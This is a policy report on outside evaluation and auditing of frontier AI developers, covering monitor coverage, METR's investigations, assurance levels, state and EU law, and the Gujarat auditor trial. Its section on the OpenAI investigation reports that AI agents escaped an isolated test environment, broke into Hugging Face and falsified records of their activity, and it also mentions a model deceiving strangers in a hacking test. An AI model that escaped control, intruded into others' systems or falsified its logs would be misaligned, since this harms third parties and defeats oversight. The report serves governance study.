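Most third-party evaluators test a model through an API, which lets their software send prompts and receive answers. They learn what the model can do, but not what the company allows it to do internally. Inside the company, models write code, run experiments and help train other models, sometimes with fewer restrictions than customers face.

A company might claim that it would catch an AI agent sabotaging its work. Developers use automated monitors, often AI models themselves, to read what agents do and flag suspicious behaviour. The monitors have to cover the behaviour and recognise it as harmful, and the flag has to reach someone who acts in time. Anthropic has reported catch rates above 80% for its monitors. If monitors with an 80% catch rate covered 90% of agents' activity and staff acted in time on 90% of the flags (both 90% figures are invented),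 the company would stop only about 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 65% of harmful actions. An outside evaluator needs access to the live system to check all three steps.

A small gap in monitoring can also matter more than its size suggests. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of internal traffic. In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, OpenAI models escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's monitors of the models' reasoning were not running on that test. The figure may have been correct for the traffic it covered, but outsiders could not tell what it left out.

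Outside evaluators can't use a model's answers to check security claims, such as which employees can access its weights. A company could build a copy of its internal systems for outsiders to test remotely, but the real systems change constantly, and evaluators would struggle to tell whether the copy still matched them.

A company can also show evaluators sensitive material more safely on site, because remote evaluators hold login details that attackers could steal. METR (2026) disclosed two attacks on its own systems. In March, attackers stole a key to public models and used up a large amount of credit. In May, others probed its public-facing systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information but treated both attacks as near misses. A developer can give on-site evaluators a company laptop, log their activity and restrict what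 they take out of the building.

### Designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues divide the design of an assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Options | Their recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do evaluators examine? | The monitoring of internal agents, the limits on what agents can reach, or whether models behave as intended | At least these three areas |
| How do they gather information? | Testing systems, questioning staff, reading documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
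| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, until they finish, or permanently | Permanently |
| When do they assess? | By invitation, on a schedule, after certain events, or unannounced | All the time, with special investigations after serious incidents |
| What are the terms? | Rules on access, confidentiality, independence and legal protection | Agree on all four before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
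| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board or a government | A named senior employee, then the board |

The sources of information work best together. A document may set out a rule that staff ignore, or staff may describe a safeguard that fails when an evaluator tests it. Interviews can also uncover things nobody wrote down. But employees may censor themselves in front of an outsider or move sensitive discussions elsewhere, and tests on live systems can set off false alarms.

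Companies can plan more easily for a visit of fixed length, but evaluators don't know how long they need until they understand the systems. If evaluators come only by invitation, a company may invite them when it expects good results. A regular schedule avoids that but gives staff time to prepare. Inspectors of food businesses and nuclear sites arrive unannounced to prevent this, which is harder at an AI company if evaluators first need vetting and equipment. A permanent team avoids that difficulty because it is already on site. The United States uses permanent inspectors in other industries. Every nuclear power plant has at least two, and slaughterhouses can't produce meat for people without a federal inspector present.

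Nobody can list in advance everything an evaluator will need. Charnock and colleagues therefore want a company to grant further requests unless it gives the evaluator a specific reason for refusing. Without this rule, evaluators would have to argue for access to each document before knowing what was in it.

AI companies may also fear that a frank assessment will become evidence against them in court. A federal court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments are voluntary, companies can avoid this risk by refusing them. Evaluators need legal protection too, such as a promise that the company won't sue them for tests within the agreed scope.

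The recommendations are weakest on escalation, the procedure for passing a serious problem to someone who can act on it. A senior employee may want to play the problem down, and a board may side with management. Charnock and colleagues want the most serious unresolved cases to go to a government body eventually, but they leave this out of their starting package because it may be hard to establish while participation is voluntary. For now, if a company refused to fix something dangerous, its own board could have the final say. UK AISI and CAISI would be obvious bodies to handle such a case, though neither could order the company to fix the problem.

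### The first assessments

By early November 2026, METR had published the results of four projects that relied on deep access to a company's internal systems or data. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, took part in two of them.

| Date | Company | Team and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Anthropic | One METR researcher, three weeks | Monitoring and security of internal agents |
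| July and August | OpenAI | METR and Redwood, six days | The Hugging Face incident |
| Published in October | OpenAI | One researcher each from METR and Redwood, three weeks | Monitoring of internal agents |
| August to October | Anthropic | METR staff equal to about 2.5 full-time people, eleven weeks | How much AI is speeding up research |

In the March project, METR found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about. METR described one as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure, so testers working from outside would probably have missed it. Anthropic fixed another within 24 hours of METR finding it. These results are good evidence that a single outsider can make a company safer in three weeks. They are weaker evidence about the overall quality of Anthropic's monitoring, because the researcher tested only part of it. In its public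 account, METR also doesn't mention any test of whether staff reviewed flags in time, or describe a formal procedure in case Anthropic refused to fix a problem.

METR reports that the three-week test at OpenAI also revealed several new vulnerabilities. Because such small teams found new problems at both companies, more probably remain.

The investigation of the Hugging Face incident was harder. OpenAI planned a two-day visit, then agreed to two more after the evaluators found problems with the data behind earlier versions of their report. The agreed scope covered seven questions about what the agents did from 7 to 13 July, although the agents were also active before and after those dates. The evaluators couldn't query the main model involved or directly access data from the relevant infrastructure. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and withdrawn it from its own researchers too.

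The evaluators estimated that the transcripts they did receive were missing about 10% of the agents' activity. They also found that agents had used techniques for falsifying the record in roughly 7% of the transcripts they reviewed. The material included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board, far too much for a small team to read in six days. The evaluators therefore gave much of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 of computing that OpenAI paid for.

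Most of that analysis used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, the model's analysis did not make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. The human evaluators noticed this and found no evidence that it was deliberate, but they could check only a fraction of the model's work by hand. In future investigations, a model from another developer could read the same sample of transcripts, and people could focus on where the two models disagreed.

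OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the project's scope and terms. The published report still describes the evaluators' methods and the limits on their access, so readers can judge how narrow the investigation was. The report is a useful account of one week of misbehaviour, but it can't show whether that week was typical.

### One claim from statement to verdict

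METR's study of research speed at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, nine times as many as the March project. The study is relevant to the company's August statement that AI had made its research faster, but not yet twice as fast.

Anthropic influenced the result before anyone collected evidence, because it wrote the statement, set the threshold of two and chose the evaluator. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, reported that Anthropic invited METR to examine its data and interview staff as the company prepared to sell shares to the public. It is hard to say which answer Anthropic would have preferred, since investors might welcome rapid progress but the company's chief executive had called on the industry in September to slow down.

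According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power used for training, staff numbers and use of AI. Anthropic let them use its models for free, which they did mostly to analyse data, and let them read the private version of the August report. This was much better access than the evaluators had at OpenAI, though METR still depended on what Anthropic had chosen to measure and record.

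The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

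Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. These estimates do not directly test the August statement, because Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress and uses a different baseline.

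The estimates varied so widely that the verdict depended heavily on other evidence, most of which is secret. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

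That is a plausible reason, since anyone who worries about the pace of AI should not want to publish instructions for speeding it up. But the same reason could justify withholding almost any good evidence about this claim. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Readers therefore know roughly how much evidence is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusion.

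Five days after METR published the study, Anthropic said it had met its threshold. METR's work may have influenced the announcement, but the company had already warned investors that this might happen soon. If the company had ignored METR, no public body would have been required to settle the disagreement.

In an earlier case, METR (2025) reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed no significant risk of sabotage leading to catastrophe. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, and METR asked for more evidence, which it received in writing and in conversation. Both Anthropic's report and METR's review were then revised several times. This probably improved both documents, but readers saw only a claim that Anthropic had already adjusted to meet METR's objections. A published list of the changes would show how much the claim had changed. METR also thought that its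 methods at the time would not have held up against a company trying to game the review.

### Levels of assurance

A short review that relies on a company's own records and a long one that checks those records independently may both conclude that the risk is low. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence such a conclusion deserves.

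| Level | Evidence behind the conclusion | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about a particular system | The best current practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading companies |
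| AAL-3 | Evidence on the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

The evidence can include a model's internals, its training process, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of safety decisions and interviews with staff. At each higher level, auditors need more of this evidence and deeper access to it.

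METR's acceleration study seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. METR's access went well beyond testing a single system, but the study examined one question rather than the whole company. The OpenAI investigation shows why AAL-4 is so far off. To rule out deception, auditors would have to prove that the company had given them every relevant record. METR and Redwood knew they were missing some records even though OpenAI was cooperating.

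Conclusions also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions under which a finding holds, and to withdraw the finding automatically when those conditions change. METR's March findings, for example, would need rechecking if Anthropic rebuilt its monitoring or gave its agents new tools.

The levels describe how much the auditors can verify, which may be far more than the public can. Auditors could reach AAL-3 and still publish only a page of conclusions. Better access therefore makes the auditors' independence more important, because readers have to trust more findings that they can't check themselves.

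### Lessons from bank examiners

American bank regulators have kept examiners inside large banks for years, and some of those examiners became too close to the banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency has a continuous presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York has also stationed staff at the big Wall Street firms. In 2009, it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to lead an internal review of its supervision. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to disagree with their superiors. One person told him they had seen regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

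Carmen Segarra joined the New York Fed's team at Goldman Sachs in 2011. She concluded that the bank had no proper company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and says her superiors pressed her to change this finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in 2012 and denied that the finding was the reason. She had secretly recorded many meetings, and in 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in which examiners seemed reluctant to challenge Goldman. A judge dismissed her lawsuit on legal grounds, so the court never decided whether her account was true.

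The New York Fed's examiners had legal authority, and a bank could not remove them. AI evaluators also work among the staff of the company they assess, but they need its consent, so they have more reason to be deferential. But METR publishes its conclusions, which lets other researchers criticise them, whereas bank examiners' findings are normally confidential, which makes a lenient report hard to detect.

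Charnock and colleagues suggest several protections that other industries already use. One is rotation, in which evaluators move on before they become too friendly with the staff. But new evaluators have to learn complicated systems from scratch, and few people are qualified. There are also so few frontier developers that an evaluator who leaves one may well go next to a competitor, taking knowledge of the first company's secrets. An easier option is for the evaluators' colleagues outside the company to review the findings regularly.

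A cooling-off period limits where evaluators can work after they leave their role. US law bars certain senior bank examiners for one year from taking paid work with a bank they supervised. A ban for AI evaluators could cover the company they assessed, so that nobody softens a report in the hope of a job there. It could also cover that company's competitors, to protect trade secrets. A year may protect secrets better in AI than in banking, because AI methods change quickly. However, such a ban could put off people who want to move between evaluation and industry.

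Editorial control, meaning the final say on the report, protects evaluators from a company that wants them to soften their findings. It doesn't help if the evaluators have come to share the company's views, so it works best alongside rotation of evaluators or review by colleagues elsewhere.

The pressure Segarra described came from her own employer, not from Goldman, and none of these rules covers that danger. An evaluation organisation that wants to be invited back could put similar pressure on its staff. Charnock and colleagues therefore want whistleblowers protected from retaliation by the evaluation organisation as well as by the developer.

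### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. He promised them ongoing access, desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under his proposal, Anthropic could redact information that was sensitive for security or commercial reasons, legally privileged or confidential to someone else, but could not remove a finding for being unfavourable.

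The weak point of the proposed rule is commercial sensitivity, which could cover almost everything about how a company trains its models and how fast they improve. Anthropic could follow the rule and still remove most of the evidence from a report, as it did in METR's acceleration study. A stricter rule could let the company withhold details from the public only if a second evaluator or a government institute could read the full version.

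OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support, but this commits their companies to very little.

Anthropic has gone further in carrying out its promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. It has also signed a White House accord whose members pledged to engage outside auditors or evaluators by the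 end of 2026.

The two OpenAI projects that METR had published by early November were short and had an end date, unlike the continuing presence that Anthropic has begun. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. A permanent team can repeat its tests as a company's systems change, but only while the company lets it stay. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally and could withdraw it the same way.

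## What outside checks do laws and pledges now require?

Anthropic and OpenAI let evaluators into their offices voluntarily, and either could stop. Four laws and one White House accord address outside checks on the largest developers. California and New York require a company only to describe how it uses outsiders. Illinois requires an annual independent audit, but not until 2028. The European Union comes closest to requiring outsiders to test the model itself, but it does so through a voluntary code with two exceptions. The accord has the nearest deadline, 31 December 2026, but no penalty for missing it.

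### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, including foreign ones. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Their developers must address risks such as cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

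These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for some high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but did not change the dates for the duties on general-purpose models.

The Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not specify who must do it. The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the Code of Practice. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter call the Code "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are among its signatories, while Meta refused to sign in July 2025.

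According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety chapter requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models. A company can skip the outside test if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code, or if it can't appoint a suitably qualified evaluator.

The first exception makes sense for small updates, which would otherwise use up the time of the few qualified evaluators. But a company can base its case for the exception partly on similar benchmark scores, and most benchmarks measure what a model can do, not how it behaves when unobserved. The second exception could reward a half-hearted search, because every good evaluator may well turn down a company that offers two weeks of access and a strict confidentiality clause.

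The company chooses the evaluator. It must also report its risk assessment to the Commission's AI Office before it puts the model on the market, so the office gets more information than the public does.

The Code is voluntary, so a company can skip the outside test without automatically breaking the law. It would then have to convince the AI Office in some other way that it had met its duties under the Act. If it failed, the Commission could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office can also demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order changes and have a model withdrawn (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). UK AISI and CAISI have none of these powers.

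The AI Office may struggle to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply mainly to a "large frontier developer", a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing threshold is ten times the EU's.

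Neither law requires a company to use an outside evaluator. The company must publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model it must also summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but it could comply by stating that none were.

New York's RAISE Act originally required third-party auditors, but legislators removed the requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments she signed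 in March 2026 replaced most of the text with language close to that of California's law.

The California and New York laws still differ in some ways. California allows 15 days to report a serious incident, and New York allows 72 hours. California's fines are capped at $1 million per violation, while New York's can reach $3 million after the first violation. A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services can also add reporting and publication requirements. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, doesn't mention a power to make companies hire an evaluator.

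To prepare for the RAISE Act, New York opened registration for developers in November, and on 17 November its Attorney General announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

The incident rules are narrow. New York's law requires developers to report only two kinds of incident. The first involves death or injury, or harm from a catastrophe that could seriously hurt more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The second involves a model that, outside a test, deceives its own developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of such a catastrophe. Under this definition, OpenAI would probably not have had to report the June breach of the Australian Medicare portal. Anthropic would probably not have had to report Mythos 5's conduct in UK AISI's hacking test, because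 it hurt nobody and the model was deceiving strangers rather than its developer.

### Illinois

Illinois uses the same template and adds an audit requirement. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

From then on, a company must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets these terms:

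- The company chooses and may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
- The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company may insist that the auditor reads it on site and takes no notes or copies.
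- The report must describe any material departures from the law, assess the company's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

This is a compliance audit, and the auditor doesn't have to test a model. If a company's framework sets a very high threshold for dangerous biological abilities, an auditor can confirm that the company measured those abilities, compared them with the threshold and recorded the result, and can then report substantial compliance. The Act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the threshold was sensible. Such an audit would be good at catching a company that ignores its own rules.

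State officials may not see the full report either. They can ask for access, but the company may redact trade secrets and security details. Anthropic gave similar reasons for removing most of the evidence from METR's study of the company's research speed. Illinois does at least require a company to describe and justify its redactions, and to keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward.

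A company that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that. Only the Attorney General can sue. A bad audit carries no penalty of its own, but it could lead the Attorney General to other violations that carry one.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a four-point plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

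The accord originally had no dates. On 3 December, the companies agreed deadlines with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own model safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
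| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to check compliance |

Oddly, companies are to hire auditors a month before the deadline for settling the standards those auditors might check. Each company also writes its own standards, so six companies could pass their audits by meeting six different sets of standards.

The auditors have no set date to finish, so a company could sign a contract on 30 December, meet the hiring deadline and receive the report in 2028. The published list of promises doesn't mention publishing the audits or showing them to the government, and it doesn't define who counts as an auditor. Anthropic already has a METR team in its offices, but METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it is unclear whether Anthropic has "hired" it.

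The only check on compliance in the list is a review by each company's own board committee, and the companies promised only to "aim" for a meeting. Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalties. Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells AI assurance, wrote in Fortune of a "giant loophole" in the deal, under the line "Who audits the AI auditors?" (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would probably gain from a rule requiring auditors to be accredited, but her question is fair.

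The pledge may still have some effect, because its deadlines are public and there are only six companies, so journalists can ask each one in January to name its auditor. The deadline for hiring an auditor also comes a year before Illinois starts to require one.

### The five instruments compared

| | Who is covered | Outside check required? | Who selects the outsider | Who sees the result | On a breach |
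|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and Code** (enforceable since August 2026) | Makers of models with systemic risk; the Code covers only signatories | Yes for signatories: a test of the model, with two exceptions | The company | The AI Office | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; orders to change or withdraw the model |
| **California SB 53** (since January 2026) | Large frontier developers | No, only a description | The company, if it uses one | The public, in summary | Fine of up to $1 million |
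| **New York RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | No, only a description | The company, if it uses one | The public, in summary | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| **Illinois SB 315** (audits from January 2028) | Large frontier developers | Yes: an annual audit of compliance | The company | The public and state officials, with redactions | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
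| **White House accord** (auditor due by 31 December 2026) | Six signatories | Yes, by pledge | The company | Not stated | No penalty |

For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. The highest fine for a single violation in New York or Illinois is $3 million, or about half an hour's revenue. A company that size would probably worry more about the publicity than about paying $3 million.

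### Describing, using and acting

A company can have a duty to describe its use of outside evaluators, to use them, or to act on what they find. Suppose that on the Friday before a planned Monday release, an outside evaluator discovers that a company's model gives working help with a biological weapon.

California and New York didn't require the company to hire the evaluator, but it must report the evaluator's involvement. It must also summarise the results of its own risk assessments, and it can't make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Neither law directly forbids the release. In Illinois, an auditor may check months later whether the company followed its procedures. In the EU, the company has to show that it has dealt with the risk, and the AI Office can intervene if it hasn't. The evaluator can't force the company to act on the finding in any of these places, and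 only the EU has a regulator that can.

The state laws contain a less obvious duty to act, because a large developer must comply with its own framework and can be fined if it doesn't. If the framework says the company will not release a model with a serious unresolved finding from an outside tester, releasing such a model would break the law.

Fining companies for breaking their own commitments rewards vague promises. A company that commits to "outside testing before every release" risks a fine each time it misses a test, but it would risk almost nothing by committing to "outside testing where appropriate." A company can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Companies still have some reason to be specific, because customers and legislators read the frameworks.

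A stronger duty to act, such as automatically stopping a release because of an evaluator's finding, could make false alarms very expensive and would give companies far more reason to pick a lenient evaluator. The EU's approach avoids some of these problems by leaving the decision to a public body, which can weigh a finding against other evidence if it has enough staff.

### Would federal law override the state audits?

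So far, no federal action has overridden the state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge those that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the agencies would need to win in court or pressure the states in some other way. Congress could override the laws directly, as the draft Great American AI Act would, but the draft has almost no chance of passing in the current Congress. Executive Order 14409 created only voluntary testing and does not affect state laws.

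Supporters of an override argue that companies release the same model nationwide and shouldn't have to follow "50 discordant" sets of rules, in the words of Trump's order. The law firm Skadden also sees an emerging "patchwork" (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The concern is serious for audits, because repeating them for every state would waste the time of the few people qualified to do them.

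For now, though, the three state laws have nearly identical definitions and enforcement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis for a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The audit requirement is the largest difference between them. If other states copied it, one auditor could probably check a developer's compliance with all the laws in one visit.

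Opponents of an override argue that states have to act because Congress hasn't. Pritzker said federal politicians had been unwilling to pass similar laws because many are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). But the same law bars Illinois cities from regulating frontier models, so the state accepts the case for uniformity within its own borders.

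The Illinois law already lets a company follow federal rules instead, if those rules require incident reporting and independent audits at least roughly as strict as its own. The White House accord probably wouldn't qualify, because it imposes no requirements. A federal law with a strict enough audit requirement would therefore avoid duplication without overriding the state law. A federal override passed before 2028 without an audit requirement would end the Illinois requirement before anyone had carried out an audit under it.

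## Who should choose, pay and license the evaluators?

The EU's code, the Illinois law and the White House accord all let an AI company choose its own evaluator. This arrangement is quick to set up, but a company that dislikes one report can hire a different evaluator for the next. Reformers have proposed three alternatives. A government could license private evaluators, a neutral clearinghouse could assign and pay them, or a public institute could do the testing with a legal right of access.

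| Design | Who pays | Who appoints | Who can dismiss | What it fixes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor hired by the company | The company | The company | The company | Little by itself | Auditors hope for repeat business |
| Private organisation with a government licence | Usually the company | Usually the company, from a licensed list | The company; the licensing body can also revoke the licence | Unqualified or discredited auditors | Hope of repeat business; politics in licensing |
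| Auditor assigned by a clearinghouse | Companies, through a common fund | The clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Hope of repeat business from the company | Influence over the clearinghouse; need for the company's cooperation |
| Public institute with a right of access | Taxpayers | The law gives it the job; ministers choose its head | Ministers or the legislature | Need for fees; fear of losing access | Political pressure; need for voluntary help from engineers |

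### The Gujarat trial

The strongest evidence on who should choose and pay auditors comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the state's environmental regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required its most polluting plants to submit a yearly audit from a firm that the plant hired and paid. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost about 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were probably skipping some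 measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose 233 for a new system in 2009 and 2010, and the other 240 kept the old one. The new system made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
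- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same places, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

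| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Soot and dust readings just under the legal limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just under the legal limit, according to the checks | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of soot and dust readings as over the limit, but the checks found 59%. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at plants in the new one, so the improvement didn't come only from replacing bad auditors with better ones.

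About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary). Most of the reduction came from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Part of the reduction reflects a few extreme readings at plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think the extreme readings were genuine.

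The researchers tested the four changes as a package, so the trial can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the incentive helped. But auditors in the new system were already reporting more pollution in the first year, before that change. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without checks, for example, a plant could secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report, and without assignment, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

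Gujarat's own audit system later improved as a result of the trial, according to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes and helped pay for this one.

### What carries over to AI

Central payment is the easiest arrangement to apply to AI, because frontier developers are few and rich. A levy of 0.1% on a company with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, more than half of UK AISI's annual budget.

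Random assignment is harder here than in the Gujarat trial, where 42 audit firms worked in the first year, because so few organisations can assess a frontier model. But it helps even when the pool is small. Suppose one of four qualified evaluators is lenient. A company that can choose may hire the lenient one every time, but under random assignment it would get that evaluator only a quarter of the time. The clearinghouse would have to exclude evaluators with ties to the company, which might sometimes leave only one or two eligible.

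Repeat checks work best with an agreed way to measure the result. In Gujarat, auditors and checkers used the same standard procedures. But two careful AI evaluators can get different results because they used different prompts, tools or amounts of computing power, or because the developer updated the model between their tests. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports widespread questions about the state of the science. A checker could still rerun automated tests on a saved copy of the model and regrade a sample of transcripts. This would catch careless work but not a badly chosen test.

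Less reliable checks need larger penalties. Suppose an evaluator gains *g* from a lenient report, the chance of a check is *c*, the chance that a check exposes the leniency is *d*, and the penalty for being caught is *L*. The evaluator is better off being honest when *c* × *d* × *L* is greater than *g*. With a 20% chance of a check, as in Gujarat, and perfect detection, the penalty must be more than five times the gain. If checks expose only half of lenient reports because methods are unsettled, it must be more than ten times the gain. Losing its licence might be a large enough penalty for a small non-profit, but a large consulting firm with other business might accept the risk.

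Paying evaluators for accuracy is the part least suited to AI. Where experts disagree about the right answer, it would reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checks their work, and an evaluator who noticed a danger that everyone else had missed could lose money.

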